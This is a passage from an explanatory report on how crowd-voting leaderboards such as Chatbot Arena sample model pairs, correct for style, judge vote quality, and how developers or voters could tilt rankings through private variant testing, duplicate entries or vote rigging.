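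This is better evidence than a simulation with artificial votes, but the saving is smaller. With thresholds below about 250 points, proximity sampling did worse than Chatbot Arena's original mix. Forcing each new comparison to include a minimum number of battles with the other selected models didn't help either, because it used votes on less informative pairs. The replay could choose only from existing votes, whereas a live site can choose which pairs to show voters.

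Strict proximity sampling breaks the condition for inverse-probability weighting because it never pairs models with distant scores. Inclusion Arena has some distant pairs from its early random phase, from placement matches and from technical failures, when the system substitutes Qwen2.5-Max for an unavailable model. But the score gap between a strong model and a weak one is still estimated mainly through chains of comparisons with intermediate models. Relying on these chains is a reasonable risk if a single score per model describes the votes well, as Wang and colleagues found for their own apps. The risk is larger on a site where single scores fit the votes poorly.

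### Stopping early and choosing prompts

A collector who sets the prompts can choose them, as well as the model pairs, for how informative they are. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) selects both the pair and the prompt, and uses a test that lets the collector stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

The test, called an e-process, resembles a series of fair bets. Someone starts with $1 and stakes part of their money on model A before each vote. If A and B are equally good, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the betting continues. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence against a tie, and the collector can check after every vote without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%. (An ordinary significance test gives more false alarms if someone keeps checking it and stops at the first positive result.)

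The choice of prompts affects how quickly evidence accumulates. If people prefer A's answers 64% of the time and the bettor stakes 28% of their money on each vote, they typically reach $20 after about 75 votes. On prompts where people prefer A 80% of the time, a bettor who stakes 60% typically reaches $20 after about 16 votes. A prompt such as "hi", which both models handle equally well, adds almost no evidence.

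The collector doesn't know in advance which prompts will separate two models, so the method uses a language model to predict this. Tests on artificial data and real preference data showed that active prompt selection could make comparisons more efficient. The paper leaves to future work how prediction errors affect the cost, and how well the final ranking reflects human judgment when preferences conflict, as they do in the three-model example. Choosing revealing prompts can also distort the result. If people prefer A on the selected prompts and B on most others, the collector has to correct for the selection or limit the conclusion to those prompts. The method suits a paid panel better than Arena, where visitors write their own prompts.

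### What Arena says it does

Arena's published policy has become less specific over time. In May 2025, LMArena gave each new model a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes, then reduced the weight to 1. The ten highest-scoring models had a weight of 3, "to ensure the best community experience". The policy also gave a weight of 1 to the best model from each of the ten leading providers, to keep the battles diverse.

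For example, a site might have 100 models, of which five are new, ten are leaders and 85 are neither. With weights of 5, 3 and 1 for these groups, the total weight is 5 × 5 + 10 × 3 + 85 × 1 = 140. If the site draws the two models in each battle independently, a new model has a 3.6% chance on each draw, a leader 2.1% and any other model 0.7%. With 10,000 votes a day, a new model would reach 3,000 votes in about four days. With a weight of 1, it would take almost three weeks.

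By 30 April 2026, Arena's policy described a public model's chance of selection as "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and for users' experience. For example, new and leading models could be sampled more often, but the policy gave no weights. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version that also covers agents, keeps the phrase "typically uniform" but drops the example. Both versions require at least 20% of battles to be between public models only, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model.

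Readers could use the 2025 policy to estimate how often a leading model appeared, but they can't do this with the 2026 versions, which leave out the example. The practice itself may not have changed. A published log of each pair's selection probability over time would let outsiders check the weighting properly.

### Strong models for visitors, votes for the rest

LMArena's users had asked for frequent access to the best models, so choosing models only for statistical reasons might drive some users away and leave fewer votes for every model. But each extra appearance by a leading model takes a place from another model. The next table uses the same 100 models, keeps the weight of new models at 5, and changes only the weight of the ten leaders.

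| Weight of each leader | Battles with at least one leader | Votes for each of the 85 other models | Their margins of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 100% | baseline |
| 3 | 38% | 86% | 8% wider |
| 30 | 93% | 29% | 85% wider |

A weight of 3 seems like a good compromise. Visitors see a leading model more than twice as often, and the other models' scores lose little precision. A weight of 30 would give visitors a leader in almost every battle, but most models would get too few votes to be measured well. Inverse-probability weighting could correct the resulting bias but not the shortage of votes.

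The two aims partly overlap at the top of the ranking. Leading models are close in strength, so battles between them are informative as well as enjoyable, and many readers care most about their order. People choosing among cheaper or smaller models are poorly served. For instance, a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers may need to compare two that rank 60th and 80th, but visitors have little reason to want either. Those votes are easier to collect from a paid panel, because its members receive the same fee whichever models they see.

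## How far do votes track the quality of an answer?

Suppose two people read the same two answers about a medicine and vote for different ones. They may have different tastes, if one likes a short answer and the other wants detail. One of them may have missed an error, such as a wrong dose. One may have made too little effort and clicked without reading. Or both may have found the answers about equal, so that chance decided which button each pressed. (Voting to help a particular model is a separate problem, because such a vote doesn't express a judgment of the answers at all.)

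These four causes need different treatment, but the record of a single vote doesn't show which one was at work. Differences of taste belong in the results. Chance averages out as votes accumulate, and better pay or checks can reduce low effort. Missed errors are harder to correct, because if most voters overlook the same kind of mistake, more votes only repeat the bias.

Low effort is sometimes visible in a person's voting history. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, whose choices it considered arbitrary. A filter like this can catch someone who votes at random for an hour, but not a usually careful voter who skims one long answer.

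### Checking the public against graduate students

In the best-known test of Arena's votes, LMSYS had graduate students check the facts in 160 battles. Each battle compared GPT-4-Turbo with either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two students judged the answers without seeing the models' names, and LMSYS counted how often they agreed with the original voter and with each other.

| Judges | Agreement, Llama-2-13B battles | Expected from independent votes | Agreement, GPT-3.5-Turbo battles | Expected from independent votes |
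|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter and student 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voter and student 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Student 1 and student 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Voters agreed with the students somewhat less than the students agreed with each other. LMSYS attributed most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and most of the disagreement between the students to prompts with no right answer. It concluded that the public's votes were of decent quality.

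A high agreement rate means little when one model is much stronger. Against Llama-2-13B, GPT-4-Turbo won 81.2% of the public's votes and 89.4% of student 1's. Two people who picked it at those rates without reading the answers would still agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The public and student 1 agreed 73% of the time, so this comparison gives no evidence that they saw the same merits in individual answers. In the other comparisons, agreement appears to exceed chance, though ties would change these chance rates a little. The margins of error are about 7 to 10 percentage points, and in the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, student 2 agreed with the public more often than with student 1.

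The win rates are more informative. Both students favoured GPT-4-Turbo more strongly than the public did. Its win rate against Llama-2-13B was 87–89% with the students and 81% with the public, and against GPT-3.5-Turbo it was 83–89% and 76%. On Arena's scale, GPT-4-Turbo led Llama-2-13B by about 250 points among the public and 330 to 370 among the students. The students' preference may have been stronger because checking facts exposed more of the weaker model's errors, but they may also have had different tastes. The test supports the claim that the public can identify a much better model. It provides very little evidence about votes between two leading models whose answers are nearly equal, and the students were not specialists in every subject that visitors asked about.

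### Errors that a confident tone hides

Experiments that tested for errors directly provide better evidence that people overlook factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of Prolific workers to mark answers for ten kinds of error and another group to score the same answers for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and details that contradicted the user's request lowered it much less.

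Low effort probably doesn't explain this result. The researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt, and workers scored these below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Most workers were therefore reading the answers, although an off-topic answer is much easier to notice than a wrong date.

Hosking and colleagues tested the effect of tone by giving the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. They also checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Workers missed more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

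Workers' ratings of assertiveness and of overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more confident, so this correlation alone doesn't show that a confident tone raises the score. The hidden instructions are stronger evidence because they changed the tone deliberately.

The models in this experiment now look very weak. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to find. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, studied long chatbot answers on medical subjects. Annotators first looked for factual errors, a language model suggested further candidates, and medical experts and fact-checkers then reviewed them. The annotators often missed errors that the reviewers confirmed, and the language model missed some that the annotators caught. These annotators were searching for errors, so people who are only choosing between two answers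 probably find fewer.

Voters show some preference for accurate answers. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scored how strongly Chatbot Arena's votes favoured various traits, with zero meaning no preference either way. More structured formatting (0.17) and greater length (0.16) scored highest. Factual correctness scored 0.11, and a more confident tone scored 0.10. Admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, so a model may lose votes for saying it isn't sure. These traits often occur together, so the scores don't show the effect of any one trait alone.

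### Length, lists and cheerfulness

In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths. List items and bold text were more closely associated with winning than length was.

Votes also vary with tone. Arena had a language model label the tone of answers from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena attributes this last result to some visitors asking the chatbot to make fun of them and voting for it when it does.

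### How style control works

Style control tries to estimate how much of a model's score comes from features such as these. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced it by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model, the same technique that Arena later used to correct for position in direct chats:

$$\ln\frac{P(a \text{ wins})}{P(b \text{ wins})} = (\xi_a - \xi_b) + \sum_f \gamma_f Z_f$$

*Z<sub>f</sub>* measures how much more of feature *f* there is in *a*'s answer than in *b*'s, and γ<sub>*f*</sub> is the estimated effect of that difference on the vote. LMSYS used four features: length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. It divided each difference by the total for both answers. For length *L*, this gives

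$$\frac{L_a - L_b}{L_a + L_b}$$

A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then put all four features on a common scale to make their effects comparable.

The estimated effect of length was 0.249. Lists, headers and bold text had effects of 0.031 or less after accounting for length. For example, suppose model A always writes 600 tokens where model B writes 400, and that this difference equals one unit on the common scale. If A wins 60% of their battles, its log-odds of winning are ln(60/40), or 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a 54% win rate and reduces A's lead from 70 rating points to 27.

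Like the corrections for direct chats, this works only because the same models appear in different situations, here with longer answers in some battles than in others. In the example, A's answers are always longer than B's by the same amount, so their battles alone couldn't separate the two effects. The estimate would have to come from other models' battles, assuming that voters respond to length in the same way whichever model wrote the answer.

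Controlling for all four features dropped Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Style's effect also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena returned to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected search votes differently.

### When formatting is part of the quality

The main objection to style control is that it may discount real quality. A worked solution to a maths problem is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be correct. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow. If A's extra 200 tokens contain a warning that the user needed, the 43 points that style control takes away were deserved. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it hoped to run randomised trials in which researchers would vary length or formatting themselves.

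Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a trial in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one of five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

On average, people slightly disliked answers with more of these features (a correlation of −0.12), whereas a reward model tended to favour them (0.36). People therefore don't seem to reward padding, and longer answers may win on public sites partly because they usually contain more information. Reward models also strongly favoured structured answers, but here the majority of people agreed with them about 85% of the time, so people may like lists even when the content is the same. Whether this is a bias depends on whether the list makes the answer easier to use.

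The largest recent study of style reached a similarly mixed conclusion. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 French votes from compar:IA, the French government's site, measuring only the text on screen when the person voted. When the analysis controlled for other formatting features, a typical difference in bold text (one standard deviation) raised the odds of winning by 19%. Controlling for length and language as well reduced this to 11%, which would turn an even match into a 52.6% win rate. Length itself raised the odds by 8%.

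Varied vocabulary had a larger effect than either, at 17%. Readers notice it only by reading the answer, unlike bold text, so it would be odd to treat it as decoration. It may be a sign of good writing, or of an answer that covers more of the subject.

Controlling for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But when Zilinskas and colleagues compared the results with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings. This is sensible because the raw ranking describes what people chose and the adjusted one shows which models depend most on presentation. A large gap between a model's two ranks is a reason to examine its answers, but it doesn't prove that voters were wrong.

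### What citations do to a vote

Citations should help voters check an answer, but they can also make a weak answer look well researched. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examined 12,249 votes by researchers on SciArena, the site for questions about scientific literature. It separately measured how many citations each answer had and how evenly they were spread over different sources. An answer that cites four papers twice each has much more diverse sources than one that cites a single paper eight times, although both have eight citations.

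Answers with more diversity had a 1.8-point higher chance of winning, but a larger total number of citations went with a 3.5-point lower chance. Both estimates are for an increase of one standard deviation, and they control for the answer's length and for how much of its content the other answer lacked. Repeated citations may have made the text harder to read or looked like padding to voters.

Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in ResearchQA, a smaller dataset with 169 usable comparisons by annotators with doctoral-level training. Those annotators also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. This is a real fault, but it is easier to spot than a cited paper that doesn't support the claim. The annotators had access to the sources, but the analysis doesn't show how often they opened them.

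Expertise did not consistently remove the preference for long answers. A typical increase in length was not reliably linked to winning in SciArena, but it was linked to a 21-point higher chance of winning in ResearchQA. The datasets differ in their questions, models and annotators, so the reason for this difference is unclear. All these figures are correlations, and an answer with more varied sources may also have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure.

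### The same models, judged more harshly

Even if voters recognise quality well, their standards can change. Taken alone, the growing share of "both are bad" votes on Chatbot Arena could have meant that the models were getting worse.

Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using only models whose versions never changed. Some were open models with published weights, and others were dated versions that companies promised to keep as they were, such as the GPT-4 of June 2023. This left about 1.26 million votes on 2,231 pairs. In its simplest form, their analysis is

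$$P(\text{both bad}) = \alpha_{\text{pair}} + \beta \times \text{months}$$

Each pair of models has its own starting level, α, so a pair of weak models can have a high share of "both are bad" votes throughout without affecting β, which depends only on how verdicts on the same two models changed. This method gave the increase of 1.7 percentage points a month. The raw share also rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

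A company could still have served a fixed model with different settings, such as a lower limit on length. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis on models whose answers had stayed about the same length, and the share still rose by 1.2 points a month. For each model, they also estimated the monthly change from pairs that did not include it and subtracted that estimate from the model's own results. Across 18 models, this cut the average rise from 1.4 points a month to 0.2. The models' results had therefore risen mostly together, as they would if the voters had changed. Separate changes by many companies would be unlikely to match so closely.

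The ranking could stay stable because a rise in standards can change a vote without changing which answer the voter prefers. Suppose a voter rates two answers 6 and 4 out of ten. If the voter accepts anything above 5, the vote goes to the first answer. If the voter's standard rises to 7, the vote becomes "both are bad". Across Arena, the models of August 2024 would have been expected to win about 78% of battles against those of May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, because voters' standards had risen as the models improved.

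The votes can't show whether people came to want more from an answer or got better at noticing its faults. Chen and colleagues suggest testing this with answers that contain known flaws. Until someone does, a rise in "both are bad" votes is poor evidence that a product has got worse, unless there was no such rise for unchanged models judged in the same period.

### One rater or twenty-five?

Someone with a budget for 1,000 votes can collect one vote on each of 1,000 prompts, or 25 votes on each of 40. If the aim is to estimate how often people prefer model A to model B, one vote per prompt is better. With *n* prompts and *k* raters for each, the variance of the estimated win rate is

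$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompts}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{n \times k}$$

The variance between prompts, σ²<sub>prompts</sub>, is large if A does much better on some prompts than on others. The variance between raters, σ²<sub>raters</sub>, measures how much votes on the same prompt differ. The budget fixes *n* × *k*, so the second part of the formula stays the same however the collector divides the votes. The first part shrinks only when there are more prompts.

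Suppose A wins 60% of votes on average, and its win rate varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The variance between prompts is then 0.04, and the variance between raters is 0.20.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Margin of error on A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 3.9 points |
| 40 | 25 | 6.8 points |

With 25 raters on each prompt, the 1,000 votes are only as precise as 200 votes on separate prompts. The formula assumes every vote comes from a different person. If a few people cast many votes each, their personal tastes add further error.

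*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same advantage in real ratings. With a fixed budget, rankings from one rating per document were consistently more stable than rankings from two ratings each on half as many documents.

One vote per prompt can't show whether people disagree. If model A wins 600 of 1,000 single votes, readers might split 60–40 on every prompt, or they might all prefer A on 600 prompts and B on the other 400. With 25 raters per prompt, the collector would see splits of around 15–10 in the first case and 25–0 in the second.

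A few raters per prompt may not be enough to reveal disagreement. If 40% of people would call an answer unsafe, three raters will all call it safe 22% of the time. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found nearly even splits on about a quarter of the conversations in its safety data, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. It warns that the usual three to five raters could easily miss this disagreement.

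Having many raters per prompt makes it possible to tell an isolated slip from a real division of opinion. One dissenter among 25 may have clicked the wrong button, but ten are unlikely to have all done so. The count doesn't show why they disagreed. Ten people might share a taste for short answers, or they might be the only ones who noticed a false claim. Asking raters the same question twice helps measure how much their votes vary by chance. In that safety study, raters who judged the same conversations twice sometimes contradicted themselves. Checking the facts then shows whether the remaining disagreement involves an error.

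The best number of raters also depends on what the collector wants to measure. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for some ways of comparing two AI models, spending a fixed budget on as many as 100 ratings per item made the result more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the required number rises when the analysis accounts for each rater's consistent habits. For one measure of the difference between models, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

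### Infinity-Chat: 25 opinions on every answer

For Infinity-Chat, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) had many raters judge answers to only 50 open-ended requests, such as requests for a metaphor or a motto, taken from real conversations with ChatGPT. For each request, they collected 25 scores on each of 15 answers and 25 preferences on each of ten pairs of answers, for a total of 18,750 scores and 12,500 pairwise comparisons.

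They measured disagreement with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here *p<sub>j</sub>* is the share of raters who gave response *j*. If everyone gives the same response, *H* is zero. With two options, a 24–1 split gives 0.24 and a 13–12 split gives almost 1. Entropy was high for most pairs in Infinity-Chat, and on some pairs the raters spread almost evenly over all the options. High entropy doesn't always mean that raters disagreed about the winner, because they could express a strong or a weak preference, and two people who preferred the same answer with different strength also raised the entropy.

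Much of the disagreement probably reflects taste, because the researchers deliberately chose requests with many good answers, such as asking for a metaphor about time. The same amount of disagreement about a drug dose, which people can look up, would be much more worrying. These results aren't a guide to how often people disagree about factual questions.

Jiang and colleagues also compared people's judgments with those of reward models and other AI judges. Agreement was weaker where people disagreed with one another or found the answers similar in quality. Part of this drop is automatic, because the human averages vary less among similar answers, so noise has more influence. Still, the drop is a reason to be cautious about using AI judges instead of people to decide close contests.

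The 50 prompts would be a poor basis for a general ranking. If a model's win rate varied between prompts as much as in the example above, the margin of error would be at least 5.5 points, no matter how many people judged each answer.

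## Can developers and voters tilt the data in a model's favour?

A high rank on Arena brings a developer publicity and can help it win customers and investors. Developers therefore have a reason to raise a model's rank even if this doesn't make the model more useful. They can test many versions and publish only the best result, or train on prompts from the site. Voters can also work out which model wrote an answer and vote for it regardless of quality.

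### Private tests before a release

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed criticism of Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, arguing that it gave a few large companies advantages that other developers lacked. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a language model developer that competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models appeared in few battles.

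The researchers combined public records of about two million battles with past leaderboards, data on Cohere's own models and 5,800 battles they ran on the site between January and March 2025. The records covered 243 public models from 42 developers. To identify the codenamed models, they asked each one who had made it and looked for consistent answers. Models sometimes get this wrong, so the counts are approximate.

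The researchers found 27 private models from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. Google had ten private models on the main site, and no university had any. Arena gave developers the scores of their private models but published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many versions and release the one voters liked best.

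Arena replied that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and applied to everyone. It said that large companies test more models because they build more, and that it had tested nine models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that every developer could test several variants, so a small laboratory could have read the earlier rules without realising that it could test 27 models at once.

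### How much does luck add?

Suppose a developer privately tests 50 identical copies of a model, and each receives 3,000 votes. Their scores will differ only by chance. If most battles are close to even, the standard error of each score is

$$\frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} = \frac{174}{\sqrt{3000 \times 0.25}} \approx 6.3 \text{ points}$$

The highest of 50 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the luckiest copy's score should be about 14 points too high.

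| Identical copies tested | Expected gain with 3,000 votes each | Expected gain with 12,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 7 points |

A gain of 14 points matters near the top, where only 26 points separated the first and tenth models in November 2026. Arena's own simulation, which started from its real data, gave a similar gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

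Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from their simulation, though their paper gives inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a short technical note, Arena objected that the result depended on how widely the researchers had assumed the variants' scores would spread. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times the error from 3,000 votes. Real differences between the variants could produce a spread that wide, but luck alone could not.

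### What fresh votes can and can't remove

The luckiest copy has no advantage in votes cast after its release, so if Arena calculates the public score from those votes alone, the expected gain from luck is zero. If Arena also counts the old votes, the gain shrinks as new votes come in. With 3,000 old votes, about nine of the 14 points would remain after 2,000 new votes, and about one after 27,000.

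New votes don't remove a gain that comes from real differences between variants. Suppose the 50 variants differ in tone, length and formatting, and their true scores among Arena's voters have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest measured score should then be about 47 points above the average. About four of those points come from luck. The other 43 reflect what these voters like, so they will remain when the same kind of people vote again.

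Arena argues that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a good argument if people elsewhere would prefer the same variant. But if the variant wins because Arena's voters like cheerful answers with many lists, someone with different tastes gains little or nothing from the 43 points. Testing whether the preference holds elsewhere would require votes from another population.

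Singh and colleagues also tried private testing on the real site. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores did not show a real difference. Chance could easily explain the gap, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still have gained several places. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so at least part of it was probably real.

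### Entering the same model twice

A developer can also benefit from luck by openly entering copies of a model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), researchers at MIT proved that, with enough models and votes, an extra copy of a competitive model improves its developer's chance of coming first. In their simulations, which treated Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the true ones, a single extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were larger on rankings with at most about 30 votes per pair of models, such as those for coding and expert prompts.

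Hays and colleagues propose asking each developer to rank its own models. The leaderboard would cap each model's score at the lowest score among the models its developer ranked above it. For example, suppose a developer enters two copies of the same model, X and Y, and ranks X first. If X scores 1,500 and Y scores 1,510, Y's score falls to 1,500. The developer's best score is always X's, and the developer had to rank X first without knowing which copy would score higher by chance, so the second copy brings almost no benefit.

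The rule works less well if developers don't know which of their models is better or have a reason to lie. A company might rank its open model above a slightly better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't pull the open one down. Another version limits the damage by ignoring the developer's ranking when two models' confidence intervals don't overlap.

### Llama 4: a version tuned for voters

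When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version it had entered on Arena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human judges. The downloadable version was different. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April, Arena said Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added the downloadable version to the site.

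Voters may have preferred the experimental version's answers, but a reader who chose Llama 4 because of its rank would have received a different model. More votes on the experimental version would not have solved this problem.

### Who receives the prompts?

Each battle gives two developers a real user's prompt, which they can use to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated from the number of battles that Google's models had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Eighty-three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

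Arena objected that the study undercounted open models by leaving out open-weight ones such as Llama and Gemma, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The study's own figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, which is close to Arena's estimate. Arena's correction doesn't address how much of the data went to two companies.

Private tests also give developers data. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant on the site to 19.4% with three. Developers who run their own models see every prompt Arena sends them, whereas those whose models run on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data about their models.

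Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI each appeared in 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. These peaks probably exaggerate the usual rates. The 5,800 battles over three months average only about 64 a day, so a model with a true rate of 22% could reach 34% on its busiest day by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap, which Arena attributes to its policy of favouring leading models.

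### Does training on Arena data raise a model's score?

To test whether access to this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model. Each copy received the same amount of training, but Arena data made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the material. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, the fixed test made from visitors' prompts.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
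|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is equivalent to about 200 rating points. Arena objected that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the experiment can't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard. That is a fair objection to the size of the estimate, but training on past prompts probably still helps with later ones, because visitors repeat prompts. Of the December 2024 prompts that Arena sent to Cohere, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

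Singh and colleagues interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted narrowly to Arena. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it wouldn't measure a general improvement in conversation. Votes from people who don't use Arena would be a better test.

### Models that quietly stop appearing

Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost disappeared from battles by April 2025, although Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. This happened to 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of closed ones. The missing notices matter more than the modest difference between these groups, because readers couldn't tell which scores had stopped reflecting new votes. Arena did not dispute the count and promised to mark retired models clearly.

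Retiring a model can distort a ranking when visitors' prompts change. In one simulation, model B beat model D 90% of the time on one task but only 20% of the time on another. If D is retired while the first task is more common, B keeps its wins and isn't compared with D when the second task becomes more common. Retiring D halfway through changed the order of all four models in the simulation. The researchers made up the win rates, so the simulation shows how the problem could arise but doesn't measure how large it is on Arena.

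In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) deleted every vote on the most influential model from a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models. Twenty-eight of the remaining models changed rank, and at least one moved ten places. This gives a rough upper limit on the effect of retiring a model, which should normally be smaller because a retired model's old votes stay in the calculation.

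### What Arena had changed by 2026

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 adopts one of them fully.

| Recommendation | Policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every model tested, including private ones | Private results go only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Any developer may test several, with no stated limit |
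| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No such rule |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | "Typically uniform", with more battles for some models |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena now also marks a model's score as preliminary if it collected votes before the model's release, and keeps the label until enough fresh votes arrive. In 2025 it had promised to do this only for developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel, with a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes. The new rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough or whether the old votes stay in the score.

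The Llama 4 episode probably prompted another rule. A developer who wants a score published at an early release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can test the public version. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test or withhold the score.

Readers still don't know how many variants a company tested before choosing one, so they can't estimate how much the choice helped. Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes private battles from its data releases, so outsiders can't use those to count the variants either.

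### Why hidden names don't fully prevent organised voting

Careless votes mostly blur the differences between models, but organised votes can shift the results in one direction. Hiding the models' names is meant to prevent this, but an answer's vocabulary, length and formatting can still reveal which model wrote it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers who worked with Arena's developers, found that simple software could tell whether a chosen model had written an answer more than 95% of the time for most of the 22 models tested. A developer could recognise its own model even more easily by checking its server records.

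Relatively few votes can change a close ranking. If a model has *n* votes from evenly matched battles and gains *k* more wins, its score rises by about 347 × *k*/*n* points. Closing a seven-point gap therefore takes extra wins equal to about 2% of the model's votes, or roughly 1,000 for a model with 50,000.

Simulations on 1.7 million past votes gave similar figures. In the study with Arena's developers, it took 696 votes to raise the second-ranked model to first, 3,127 to raise the fifth to first, and 381 to raise the lowest-ranked model four places. But the model an organiser wants to promote appears in few battles, so the organiser would need about 45,000 battles to cast those 696 votes.

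*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reduce this waste by also using battles between other models. A false vote against a close rival lowers the rival's score, which can raise the favoured model's rank. In the paper's simulations, rigging hundreds of new votes was enough to improve a model's rank. One model rose 15 places, whereas about 27,000 normal votes would have raised it only one.

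None of these studies manipulated the live site, and in January 2025 Arena's developers said they knew of no attempt to manipulate it. The simulations use old votes, so they can't show how quickly Arena's staff would notice an attack.

### Influence without false votes

People can also help a model while voting honestly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated users who asked questions only in a language the chosen model handled unusually well. Adding up to 10,000 of these battles to about 100,000 real ones raised some models by 15 places. A filter for false votes would not catch this, because each vote expresses a real preference.

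Developers could get a similar effect by entering extra copies of another model that loses to their own but usually beats their own model's rivals. Ten copies raised some models by up to 15 places, though gains of one to seven were more typical. Combining extra copies with chosen prompts raised one model 45 places.

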